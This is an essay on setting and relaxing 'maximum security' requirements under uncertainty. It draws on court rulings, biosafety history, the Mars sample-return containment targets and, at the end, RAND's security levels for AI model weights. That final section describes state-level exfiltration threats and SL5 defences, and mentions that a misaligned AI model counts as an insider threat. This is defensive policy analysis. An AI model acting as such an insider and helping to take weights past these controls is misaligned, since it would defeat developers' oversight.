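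A calculation shows how far this is from a weight. Suppose there are 200 innocent people on board and $M$ people in the target, and let $q$ be the chance that the hijacker really means to crash. If he does, the passengers die whatever the minister orders. If he doesn't, shooting kills 200 people who would have landed safely. A minister who gives each passenger's life $w$ times the weight of a life on the ground should shoot if

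$$qM>200\,w\,(1-q).$$

| Weight of a passenger's life, $w$ | Shoot if $q$ is above, with 5,000 in the target | Shoot if $q$ is above, with 50,000 in the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 29% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 80% | 29% |
| Constraint | Never | Never |

Even with a weight of 100, a large enough target outweighs the passengers. If the minister assumes the worst, so that $q$ is 1, the right-hand side of the formula is zero and the passengers count for nothing, whatever weight they are given. This amounts to the argument that they are doomed anyway, which the Federal Constitutional Court rejected because a person's life has the same protection however little of it is left.

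The judges also doubted that a minister could know that the passengers were doomed. An association of pilots told them that interceptors can get only so close to a suspicious aircraft, and that the hijackers' aims would generally be guesswork until the end. The association expected that orders to shoot would come too early. An organisation of cabin crew added that messages between the cabin, the cockpit and the ground are slow and often wrong, while the situation on board can change in seconds.

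The judges rejected several other arguments too. They called the idea that passengers consent to being shot down by boarding the plane an "entirely preposterous fiction". They thought describing the passengers as part of the weapon denied that the passengers were human beings. They agreed that the state has a duty to protect the people on the ground and a wide choice of means, but held that it may use only means the constitution allows.

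A better version of the argument from consent imagines someone who doesn't yet know whether she will be on the aircraft or in the tower. She might prefer a law that allows shooting the aircraft down, because it lowers her chance of being killed. But it does so only if ministers judge the hijackers' intentions reasonably well, which the pilots' evidence gives reason to doubt. She also hasn't actually agreed to anything. Still, anyone who accepts the judgment has to accept that thousands of people might die because of the constraint, even when ministers could be nearly certain of the hijackers' intentions.

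The constraint protects only innocent people. If everyone on board is an attacker, the judges concluded, shooting down the aircraft can be proportionate, because it aims to save lives and may succeed, and no milder measure works as well once the others have failed. The attackers can also save themselves at any time by turning away. They are responsible for any uncertainty about their intentions, because they can easily clear it up. The provision was void even for these cases because of the problem with military weapons.

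### Searching for sleepers

After the September 2001 attacks, the German police looked for "sleepers", terrorists living quietly until someone called on them. In North Rhine-Westphalia they obtained about 5 million records from universities, registration offices and other bodies. They searched these for Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students and came from certain countries. About 11,000 people matched. Even if ten of them had been terrorists, more than 99.9% would have been innocent. As far as anyone could tell, the search exposed no sleepers.

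A Moroccan student complained, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006) found in his favour. The judges held that the police may carry out this kind of search only if there is a specific danger to something very important, such as a person's life or the security of the state. They may not do it purely as a precaution, or because of a general threat such as the continuing threat of terrorism since September 2001. Kett-Straub remarks in *Data Screening of Muslim Sleepers Unconstitutional* that the news must have shocked the police and the intelligence agencies.

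The court could have set a higher threshold by requiring a "present" danger, which in German police law means that the harm has already begun or is almost certain to happen very soon. According to the civil liberties group Humanistische Union's *Bundesverfassungsgericht und Rasterfahndung*, the judges thought this too narrow, because a data search takes so much work that the police would always start too late. The lower threshold of a specific danger can be met over a long period, but the danger has to rest on facts and not on vague indications or suspicion.

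Judge Evelyn Haas disagreed. The summary of her separate opinion in the Federal Constitutional Court's *1 BvR 518/02* lists three points: the intrusion was slight, there were factual signs of a terrorist threat, and proportionality requires less probability when the possible harm is greater. Her last point is reasonable and resembles the Kalkar principle, but without a limit it would let the police justify a search by imagining a bad enough attack. The majority set a limit by requiring facts even when many lives are threatened.

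The Federal Constitutional Court has since applied a similar threshold to newer methods. In *1 BvR 3214/15* (2020), it ruled that authorities trying to prevent harm may search a shared database of terrorism suspects for new connections only when there is at least a sufficiently specific danger.

### Who has to pay for uncertainty

Kalkar's call for the best possible protection does not carry over directly to mass surveillance, because the burden falls on different people. The reactor's operator wanted to do something dangerous and needed permission. The neighbours' right to life was a reason to demand more protection, and the operator could avoid the burden by not building. In the other two cases, the protection itself burdened people who had done nothing dangerous, and their rights were a reason to limit it.

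Uncertainty therefore counted against different people. At Kalkar, it was a reason to make the operator do more. In the search for sleepers, it was a reason for the police to hold back, because they wanted to intrude on students whom they had no particular reason to suspect. When only attackers were on board an aircraft, it counted against the attackers. Across these cases, uncertainty about a danger should count against whoever creates it, which is a useful guide when someone proposes the maximum-security rule. For example, a laboratory's neighbours shouldn't have to put up with searches because of the pathogens it keeps.

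The pattern has exceptions. The farmer at Kalkar had to live with a residual risk he hadn't agreed to, and strict reactor requirements raise the price of electricity for people who never asked for them. But these burdens were small or widely shared, while the passengers would have lost their lives.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two groups of researchers, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found that the H5N1 bird flu virus could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals. The virus rarely infected people, but about 60% of the nearly 600 known to have caught it had died. Mild cases may have gone unnoticed, so the true death rate could have been lower. The groups submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

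The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review them. In December 2011, the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had never made such a recommendation before. The journals were willing to consider it if the government found a way to give the details to scientists who needed them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but the pause eventually lasted a year.

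The people who wanted secrecy had several good arguments. Nobody can withdraw a paper once it is out. A hostile state or a well-trained terrorist might use the details, and a careless laboratory might repeat the work and let the virus escape. They also doubted that the details would help much in spotting dangerous viruses in nature, since many countries were slow to analyse samples.

Supporters of publication answered that health officials needed to know what changes to look for, and that vaccine makers could prepare. Many people had already seen the manuscripts, so secrecy might not last. If other laboratories would reach the same result within three years, secrecy could delay its spread by three years at most. Countries with outbreaks also had to share their samples. Indonesia had stopped doing so in 2007 because it feared it couldn't afford the vaccines made from them, and withholding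 research results could have revived that dispute.

In February 2012 participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The advisory board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further clarification. Both appeared within three months.

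The majority's reasons for the change were that the revised papers would not immediately enable anyone to misuse the work, that new evidence showed a benefit for disease surveillance, and that international cooperation against flu depends on sharing information. American laws on export control and freedom of information also made it hard to share the details with some people and not others. But Michael Osterholm, a member who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had chosen the speakers and the agenda in a way that favoured publication. Although the board had more information in March, some members doubted that they had heard both sides fairly, so the reversal doesn't prove that the board had been wrong in December.

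Both sides weighed openness against safety rather than treating it as a constraint, but they disagreed about the weights and about what secrecy could achieve. The board's first recommendation also stopped short of the strongest protection available, which would have been to publish nothing. The recommendation was a sensible compromise, but it failed partly because nobody had set up a way to share the omitted details.

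*Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) describes such compromises for robotics. Researchers can release their work in stages and watch for misuse, remove the most dangerous details, or give access only to people who identify themselves and accept conditions. Righetti and Boulanin think that closing research indiscriminately would be very damaging. They would first ask how ready the work is for misuse and who will be able to get it. A theoretical paper, for example, is less dangerous than finished software because a reader has to do much more work to misuse it. AI developers have the same options when they decide whether to release a model's weights.

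Their example of a risk matrix shows how a weight can also undervalue security. The matrix scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies them. A harm of the greatest severity and lowest likelihood scores 3, which falls in the range that may need no action. A flu pandemic that kills millions would score the same as a minor accident that is very likely. Someone who uses this matrix should look separately at any harm that could be catastrophic.

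### Would a catastrophe destroy the rights too?

The best reply from the security side is that rights and open research wouldn't survive a catastrophe either. People killed in one would have no privacy left to protect, and a severe pandemic would close universities. On this argument, someone who cares about rights should want whatever protection prevents the worst. Burgess (2010), in *L'éthique politique de la sécurité*, argues that decision-makers have an ethical duty to use the precautionary principle in public security, as they do for health and the environment.

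The reply is partly right. The German judges accepted that the state has a duty to protect life, and a government that ignores a deadly threat is not respecting its citizens' rights. But the reply goes back to weighing rights instead of treating them as a constraint, because it compares the rights lost in a catastrophe with those lost through protection. Suppose a country of 80 million people can search the records of 5 million, and each search is a thousandth as bad as losing all one's rights in a catastrophe that spares nobody. Together, the searches are as bad as 5,000 people losing all their rights, so they are worthwhile if they cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 16,000. The police had no evidence that a search would reduce the chance even that much. But if they assume that the catastrophe is coming and that the search will help, they can justify searching everyone.

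The reply also fits very few threats. A hijacked aircraft could kill thousands of people, but the state and its courts would keep working. The judges in the aircraft case drew this distinction. They left open whether citizens might have a duty to sacrifice their lives in an attack meant to destroy the state and its legal order, because the law before them did not concern such attacks. The reply does not help a museum director, and it is much weaker for an ordinary terrorist plot than for something that could kill most people or end free government.

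Protective measures can also make a catastrophe more likely. In the winter of 2002 to 2003, Chinese officials kept quiet about the first cases of SARS, which gave the disease time to spread, so openness would have been safer. If secrecy and publication can each lead to a pandemic, assuming the worst gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Threshold deontologists believe in moral constraints but think they give way when the alternative is terrible enough. This seems more reasonable than letting millions die to avoid reading one person's mail. But if an official only has to assume the worst, every threat that might be catastrophic crosses the threshold, and the constraint never protects anyone. So a defender of this view should require evidence of the danger, and evidence that the measure would prevent it, before setting the constraint aside.

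### Signs that nobody weighed the value

A reviewer can start by substituting a much harsher measure into the official argument. If the argument for reading the guards' messages would equally justify searching their homes, its author hasn't considered how reading the messages affects the guards. Arguments based on the continuing threat of terrorism since 2001 were of this kind, because they could justify almost any search for as long as the threat lasted.

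She should then look at the options the planners compared. If they considered only full publication and complete secrecy, they probably did not try to keep any of the benefits of openness. The planners may also praise privacy in the plan's introduction and then never mention it again. In that case she can ask which option they changed or rejected because of privacy.

It also matters whose views were heard. The pilots and cabin crew knew things about hijackings that lawmakers had apparently overlooked when they wrote the aircraft law. When planners say that the people affected have consented, a reviewer should find out when they were asked and whether they could have refused. Security can also be the neglected value, as Osterholm thought it was at the board's second meeting.

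People may also treat a value as a fixed constraint or as something to be weighed, depending on which suits their conclusion. An official who calls safety non-negotiable but wants to "balance" privacy is treating safety as a constraint and privacy as something to be weighed, and she should explain why. Kohno and colleagues warn researchers against using an ethical framework to justify something they have already decided to do, and add that sometimes researchers must decide not to go ahead.

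## Setting the requirement and reviewing it

A requirement for "maximum security" is hard to check, because the builder can't tell from those words when he has finished and an inspector can't tell what to look for. The museum director can replace the phrase with a performance target or a list of measures, or she can decide not to borrow the painting after all, which anyone can check.

| Form of requirement | Example | How an inspector checks it |
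|---|---|---|
| Performance target | Four people with power tools need at least 30 minutes to reach the painting | Hires a team to try |
| Specified measure | A steel door 10 cm thick, and two guards every night | Measures the door and counts the guards |
| Decision not to proceed | The museum doesn't borrow the painting | Looks for the painting |

A target lets the builder find a cheaper way to keep thieves out, but somebody has to test that method realistically. Specified measures are easy to inspect, but the museum can keep complying with them long after thieves have bought better drills. If the museum declines the painting, it avoids the risk but loses all of the benefit, and the owner may lend the painting to a museum with worse locks.

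Whichever she chooses, she also has to say who must prove what. In the German cases, uncertainty generally counted against whoever created the danger, so a laboratory that wants to handle a pathogen should have to show that it meets the requirement. But whoever sets the requirement should have to say in advance what evidence would lower it. Otherwise the laboratory has a burden of proof it can never meet.

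### One in a million for Mars

In 1997 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended that laboratories treat any rock and soil brought back from Mars as hazardous until tests showed otherwise. The committee thought that the samples were unlikely to contain harmful organisms but couldn't rule them out. Under its recommendation, a scientist who wants to take a sample out of containment has to show that it is safe.

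This presumption leaves open how good the containment must be. In 2012 a study group of the European Science Foundation recommended that the chance of releasing even one unsterilised Martian particle 0.01 micrometres or more across should be below one in a million. The group based the size on biology. The smallest known free-living bacteria are about 0.2 micrometres across, but viruses and the particles that some bacteria use to pass genes to each other are smaller, so the group chose a limit below all of these. The one-in-a-million figure is instead a judgment about how small a risk the public should have to accept, and planners had already used it with a larger particle size.

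The target is useful under deep uncertainty because it concerns only the release. Nobody can estimate the chance $h$ that a Martian particle would do serious harm on Earth, but engineers can estimate the chance that a seal leaks. If they keep the chance of a release below $10^{-6}$, the chance of harm is below

$$10^{-6}\times h\le 10^{-6},$$

even if they assume the worst and set $h$ to 1. The maximum-security rule, read literally, would demand more, since sterilising every sample or leaving it on Mars is safer than any container. Sterilisation might also destroy the traces of life that scientists most want to find.

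Engineers can't prove such a small probability by testing the whole system. If a capsule survives $N$ landings without a leak, they can be 95% confident only that the chance of a leak is below about $3/N$, so they would need three million landings. They rely on several barriers instead. In the mission that NASA and the European Space Agency designed, a spacecraft in Mars orbit would seal the sample tubes inside further containers. A capsule would then carry them to the Utah desert. It would have no parachute, because a parachute might fail to open. Scientists would study the samples in a laboratory as strict as those that handle Ebola.

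Suppose two barriers each fail once in 1,000 missions. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together once in a million missions, and engineers can test each barrier a few thousand times. But if one in a hundred failures of the first barrier also breaks the second, both fail in about 11 missions in a million. An inspector should therefore spend more time on anything that could break both barriers, such as a crash onto rock, than on each barrier's own record.

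In 2022 a working group of COSPAR, the international committee that sets planetary protection policy, published a framework for deciding when samples from Mars can leave containment. The group had concluded that nobody could predict what an unknown organism would do on Earth, so it asked only whether tests could rule out Martian life in the samples. The testers start by assuming that the samples contain life. If they can't rule it out, the samples stay in containment while experts review the next step.

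Invented figures can illustrate how much testing this might take. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a sample contains life, and that if it does, each portion tested has a 30% chance of revealing it. After 20 clean portions, the chance of life is below one in a million. Someone who starts from an even chance would need 39 clean portions to get below the same level. The 30% is the weak point, because nobody knows how often a test would reveal a kind of life no one has seen.

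The target has already led to a lower requirement for one mission. Japan's space agency plans to collect material from Phobos, a moon of Mars that has picked up debris from the planet. Studies found that violent impacts and long exposure to radiation would have killed almost anything living in the debris. In 2019 COSPAR accepted that the chance of bringing back a living Martian organism was below one in a million, so the Phobos samples don't need containment.

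No spacecraft has yet brought anything back from the surface of Mars. *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (Smith, 2026) reports that NASA ended its joint sample-return mission in 2025 because the estimated cost had reached \$11 billion. Space.com's *NASA kick-starts a fresh push to bring Mars samples home* mentions a lower estimate of about \$8 billion, with samples arriving as early as 2035. A new NASA team starts work in January 2027 and will report the following winter. Its tasks include finding out whether NASA can remove some of the mission's constraints, so outsiders should watch what happens to the containment requirement.

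China may be the first to return samples from Mars. Its Tianwen-3 mission should launch in 2028 and bring back about 500 grams in 2031. The mission's chief scientist, Hou Zengqian, lists planetary protection among its main challenges in *China on track to launch Mars sample-return mission in 2028*. Clubic's *La Chine ramènera-t-elle des échantillons martiens sur Terre en première ?* reports that the samples will go to a laboratory designed for studying them safely. In Global Times' *NASA renews Mars sample-return push as US media cites China pressure* (2026), the Chinese space expert Pang Zhihao warns that rushing to be first could reduce testing. Reduced testing is particularly dangerous when the requirement is one in a million, because nobody could tell from a single successful landing that engineers had achieved only one in a thousand.

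### The open hatch of Apollo 11

NASA had tried quarantine before. In the 1960s scientists couldn't rule out microbes on the Moon, so NASA agreed to isolate returning astronauts for 21 days and examine the rocks behind sealed barriers in a special laboratory in Houston. When the Apollo 11 crew reached their recovery ship in July 1969, they went into a sealed trailer.

But the capsule had vented cabin air on its way down. After it landed in the Pacific, a swimmer opened the hatch and threw in isolation suits, so lunar dust could escape before the astronauts had put them on. NASA had considered lifting the closed capsule onto the ship with the crew inside, but thought this was too risky for them. Gloves and seals later failed in the laboratory. The historian Dagomar Degroot, who studied the programme's records, reported in 2023 that about two dozen workers had been exposed to lunar material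 and had to go into quarantine.

Strict measures at one stage can't make up for a gap at another. Suppose the trailer and the laboratory each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a leak, and the open hatch had a 1 in 10 chance. The total chance of a release would then have been about 1 in 10, and making the laboratory a hundred times safer would hardly have changed it. If NASA had set a target for the whole journey, it would have had to confront the problem of the hatch before launch.

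Scientists exposed mice, quail, fish and plants to lunar material and found no infection, so NASA dropped the quarantine after Apollo 14 in 1971. The tests were good evidence that the Moon was harmless, but not that the quarantine worked, because there had been nothing to contain.

### How the DNA guidelines came down

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might spread among people. The following February about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if researchers matched the containment to the estimated danger. ORF Middle East, a research organisation, credits the meeting with influencing the American rules and the biosafety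 levels that laboratories now use worldwide.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its guidelines in June 1976, for the research it funded. They combined all three forms of requirement:

- Physical containment was a specified measure with four levels. P1 was an ordinary laboratory with good habits, while P4 meant airlocks, sealed cabinets and treatment of all waste.
- Biological containment included a performance target. At the level called EK2, no more than 1 in 100 million bacteria could keep the new DNA going outside the laboratory.
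- The guidelines banned some experiments outright, such as copying the genes for powerful toxins.

Researchers could trade physical containment against biological containment. For most experiments with primate DNA, they could use EK2 bacteria in a P4 laboratory, or work at P3 with bacteria that had passed further tests in animals and people.

A revision that took effect in January 1979 lowered these requirements for many experiments. In 1980 the NIH moved most work with K-12, the weakened laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, down to P1, and in 1981 it exempted most of that work altogether.

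Some of the evidence came from volunteers who had swallowed K-12, which disappeared from their bodies within days. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that adding a piece of foreign DNA wouldn't turn K-12 into an epidemic strain, because it lacked too many of the traits it would need. The same year, Shing Chang and Stanley Cohen showed that bacteria could join foreign DNA to their own without a scientist's help, which suggested that similar combinations had long been occurring in nature.

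A group led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH tested the original fear most directly. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The bacteria didn't infect the mice, although a tiny dose of the virus would have. Critics pointed out that some preparations of the recombinant DNA did infect mice when the researchers injected them without the bacteria, but even these were much less infectious than the virus.

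The historian Susan Wright has argued that the consensus owed too much to politics. In her account, the specialists at Falmouth answered a narrow question about epidemics caused by K-12 and did not address infections among laboratory workers or the use of other bacteria. She also argues that scientists wanted to avoid legislation and keep up with foreign and commercial competitors. Her criticism is fair about how quickly the conclusions spread beyond K-12, but less persuasive about K-12 itself, since the experiments on volunteers and mice would have given the same results whatever the scientists wanted.

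### Herley's ratchet

An argument by Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, seems to rule out this history. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), he claims that new information can justify adding a security measure, but no observation can justify removing one.

Let $Y$ be the set of systems that will never suffer a breach, and let $X$ be the set of systems that use a particular measure. To call the measure necessary is to claim that

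$$Y\subseteq X .$$

To refute this, someone must produce a system that belongs to $Y$ but not to $X$. A breach shows that a system is outside $Y$, but nothing can show that a system is inside, because it may be breached tomorrow. Herley used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, and this doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are unsafe. A single breach, however, refutes the claim that a measure is sufficient. People therefore add measures after failures but don't remove them after years without trouble.

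Calling the measure an improvement instead of a necessity doesn't make the claim much easier to test. Lifeboats make no difference to how passengers fare unless the ship sinks, and supporters of any measure can likewise explain a missing difference by saying that the threat hasn't occurred yet. The difference may also be too small to detect. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, a year-long trial of a measure that halves the risk would need about 47 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of showing an effect.

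Measures that make sense separately can then be impossible to follow together. Using a different random password of 40 binary digits for each of 100 accounts protects every account from a breach at another. A user who relies on memory has to learn 4,525 random binary digits, 4,000 for the passwords and about 525 for which password goes with which account. Herley compares this to memorising the first 1,362 places of π. He also notes that a mistake does less harm when most of the work comes at the start, as with a new method of encryption, than when people must repeat it every day.

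His logic holds for the DNA guidelines. No experiment showed that P3 containment was unnecessary, and an epidemic caused by a recombinant bacterium in 1985 would have refuted the people who lowered the levels. But the requirements fell anyway, so his conclusion that they can only rise is too strong as a prediction. Even password requirements, his favourite example, eventually fell. In IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness* (2017), he says that it took decades to find out how much of the old password advice was wrong.

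The difference in speed is probably due to how people stated the danger. The biologists feared particular events, such as K-12 settling in a human gut or carrying a tumour virus into an animal, and they could test whether these happened. Herley recommends making security claims testable too, by stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" isn't a testable condition, because anyone can say afterwards that the attacker wasn't motivated enough. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, add that people clarify vague claims when they have to name the evidence that would refute them.

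The biologists also had a strong reason to want lower requirements, and they could argue their case before the committee that set them. Computer users who waste a few minutes on passwords seldom organise to change the rules. Because the NIH lowered the levels in stages, biologists gained experience of working with less containment at each stage. Ten years without incident at P2 are some evidence that P2 is enough, which ten such years at P3 could not provide.

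### When the first failure may be the last

Relaxing a requirement in stages makes sense only if people can survive a mistake, and with mirror life they might not. Mirror life, which does not yet exist, would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria, argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should. They said that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then infect many species and spread irreversibly. They called their analysis uncertain but couldn't rule this out.

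They considered the kinds of containment that had satisfied people in the 1970s inadequate. Scientists could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that doesn't occur in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat the safeguard. Accidents happen even in high-containment laboratories. If one laboratory had perfect containment, someone else could copy its methods and leave out the safeguards, and a target of one in a million for the first laboratory would not reduce the risk from the second. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

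The case for not proceeding is also stronger here because people would give up little. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits beyond scientific curiosity, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror organisms. Unlike the vault on bad ground, this case comes close to meeting Rawls's condition that the chooser care little for what she might gain.

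Warnings didn't prevent funding for work towards mirror cells. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* dates the first concerns to 1992, but the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants for such work in 2019, worth nearly \$4 million in total (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Adamala and colleagues therefore want funders to refuse to support it and governments to ban it "unless compelling evidence emerges" that mirror life wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous.

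That puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build it, and Herley would ask what the evidence could look like. Scientists can gather some without making an organism, for example by studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports modelling which suggests that natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild. If this is right, mirror bacteria are less likely to spread through soil and water. They might still multiply inside a patient whose immune system fails to detect them, so a sensible exit criterion would require good evidence on both points.

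By 2026 international bodies were also calling for prevention. The UN Scientific Advisory Board said in March that international guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible, which most estimates put at least a decade away. In July, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford et al., 2026) argued that rules which adapt as evidence comes in would give little protection, because there may be few warning signs before the first organism is created and no remedy afterwards. It recommends that the United States promise not to create mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is trying to.

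The remaining disagreement is largely about how much related research to restrict. Adamala and colleagues would also stop the production of some advanced components but allow most work on mirror molecules. Experts at a meeting described in the UK government's *Mirror life* wanted a clear distinction between single molecules and anything that can reproduce. At a panel reported in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher preferred a few clear, narrow red lines to sweeping global frameworks. Compliance with narrow lines is easier to check, but the lines need more frequent review because new methods may get around them.

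### Putting the exit in writing

The museum director can now write a requirement that someone could prove wrong. She might claim that if four people with power tools attack at night without inside help, a second night guard cuts the time before the police are alerted from ten minutes to two, instead of just calling the guard essential. She can rehearse the attack ten times with the second guard and ten times without him. If he makes no difference, she should drop him or name another situation in which he would, and test that.

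The evidence needed to lower a requirement depends on the harm. If the museum could accept a 1% chance of losing a minor picture on each loan, then 300 loans without a loss under the cheaper protection would be reasonable evidence that it is good enough. For a harm whose chance must stay below one in a million, the museum would need three million such loans, so experience can't provide enough evidence. The exit criterion must then rest on evidence that some necessary step can't happen, such as K-12 settling in the gut. When the threat is theft, a record without losses may only mean that thieves haven't noticed the change, so hiring people to attack the protection is a better test.

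She also needs a date for the next review. Suppose a review costs $R$, the protection costs $c$ a year, and each year there is a chance $h$ that it becomes unnecessary. If it does so between reviews, the museum wastes money for half the interval $T$ on average, so reviews and waste together cost about

$$\frac{R}{T}+\frac{hcT}{2}\quad\text{a year, which is lowest at}\quad T=\sqrt{\frac{2R}{hc}} .$$

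She should review once a year if a review costs 50,000, protection costs 1 million a year and the chance is 10%. The threat may also outgrow the protection. If there is a 5% chance of this each year, and the museum would then lose an extra 2 million a year on average until someone noticed, we add 100,000 to $hc$ by the same reasoning, and the interval shortens to about eight and a half months.

These chances are guesses under deep uncertainty, so the review date should only be a deadline. Events such as a new method of attack, a cheaper measure or a result that meets the exit criterion should bring the review forward. AI developers use capability thresholds in a similar way.

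Reviews are often missed, so the requirement should specify what happens if this one is. A power to search innocent people's records should lapse, because otherwise their records would stay open to search just because an official was late. A ban on creating mirror life should stay in force, because a missed review doesn't justify risking something irreversible. The vault falls between these cases, so the director could keep it but lose the budget for upgrades until the review takes place.

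The choice of reviewers matters too. The NIH was promoting recombinant DNA research while deciding how tightly to restrict it, and in 1978 the government added more people from outside the field to its advisory committee. Auditors had a similar worry about the nuclear regulator's staff, who both assessed the threat and collected the industry's objections. A review panel should include someone who pays for the protection and someone who would be hurt if it failed, and neither should choose which evidence the others see.

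## A worked application: protecting AI model weights

The theft of an AI model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what the model learned in training, is harder to detect and undo than the theft of a painting. The thief copies the weights and leaves the originals in place, so the company may not notice. Recovering the stolen copy may not undo the theft, because the thief can make as many further copies as he likes.

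Stealing the weights also saves the thief most of the cost of training a model. RAND, an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of \$78 million for GPT-4 and nearly \$200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Someone who has such a model's weights can run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

He also escapes the developer's supervision, because the developer can't ban him from running his own copy as it could ban a customer who misused its model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls a developer's safeguards "effectively meaningless" once other people hold the weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked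 irreversibly.

Under the maximum-security rule, a developer should adopt SL5, the highest of RAND's five levels of protection, even if no one yet knows how dangerous its models will be or what SL5 will cost.

### The attacker behind each level

RAND defined the levels by the attackers that each should usually stop, much as the nuclear regulator does with its design basis threat.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
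|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Far fewer people with access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four layers |
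| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

For SL5, the credible worst case is an attack by an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to \$1 billion (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*). Such an attacker can study the defence first and adapt to it, so the developer can't take much comfort from a weakness being rare.

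RAND included a method of theft in the list of threats behind the levels only if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that weren't public. These criteria exclude pure speculation, but the list is probably still too short, since national security experts told RAND that most of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

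RAND defines an SL5 system as one that someone could "plausibly" claim would stop most top-priority state operations, which is less than complete protection. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A developer that buys SL5 therefore doesn't know how much risk it is removing, and this matters as much as not knowing the price.

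### What SL5 now requires

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security specialists from AI companies, government and data centre firms, published the first draft of its standard in March 2026. The draft covers only measures that developers have to plan years ahead. Among other things, Thiergart and colleagues would require:

- A network with no outside connection for developing, training and internally using the most sensitive models. The weights sit inside it in "weight enclaves", each within a single building, where only code that staff have tested and signed can run.
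- A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted storage devices.
- Shielded rooms, normally without windows, where two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times.
- Five tiers of staff vetting. People in the top tier accept intensive monitoring and restrictions on their later employment.
- AI chips with security features that current commercial chips only partly have, so developers need to approach manufacturers while the chips are still being designed.

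The limit on outgoing data shows why experts disagree about how much of a burden SL5 would be. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second. Copying all the weights would take about 23 days, which gives the developer time to notice. Yet one megabyte can hold roughly 250,000 tokens of text, so a limit of one megabyte a second would hardly affect people who only want the model's answers. It would hinder training one model across several data centres much more, because the centres have to exchange far more data. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were incredibly useful and almost no burden, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

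Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect data designed to sabotage a model, or whether long-distance links between sites can ever be safe from the most capable states. They also count a misaligned AI model as an insider threat, but this draft has no measures specifically against one.

### How secure developers are, and how long SL5 would take

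There is little public evidence about developers' actual security. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most developers at SL2 to SL3. This is an outsider's estimate, probably a couple of years old, and not based on an inspection.

According to AI Lab Watch, a website that follows developers' safety practices, Google DeepMind's published plan recommends security levels from about SL2 to about SL4 for increasingly capable models. Even for the point at which humans are basically out of the loop in AI research, the plan recommends only SL4, one level below the top. AI Lab Watch complains that these are only recommendations and that DeepMind gives no details that would make them credible.

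Developers can reach SL3 fairly quickly. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against organised crime and insiders, designed to be introduced in stages over six to 12 months.

Estimates for SL5 differ more. In 2024, RAND considered it impossible to achieve at the time, and according to the forum summary, it could take five years of research and massive investment. In the May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said the Task Force wanted American developers to have the option within three years. The Task Force's draft standard now sets a target of 2028 or 2029.

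RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies can already use proven technology to build SL5 data centres for running trained models. These centres would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A developer couldn't simply move its research into one. The proposal is still a design, and RAND wants prototypes next.

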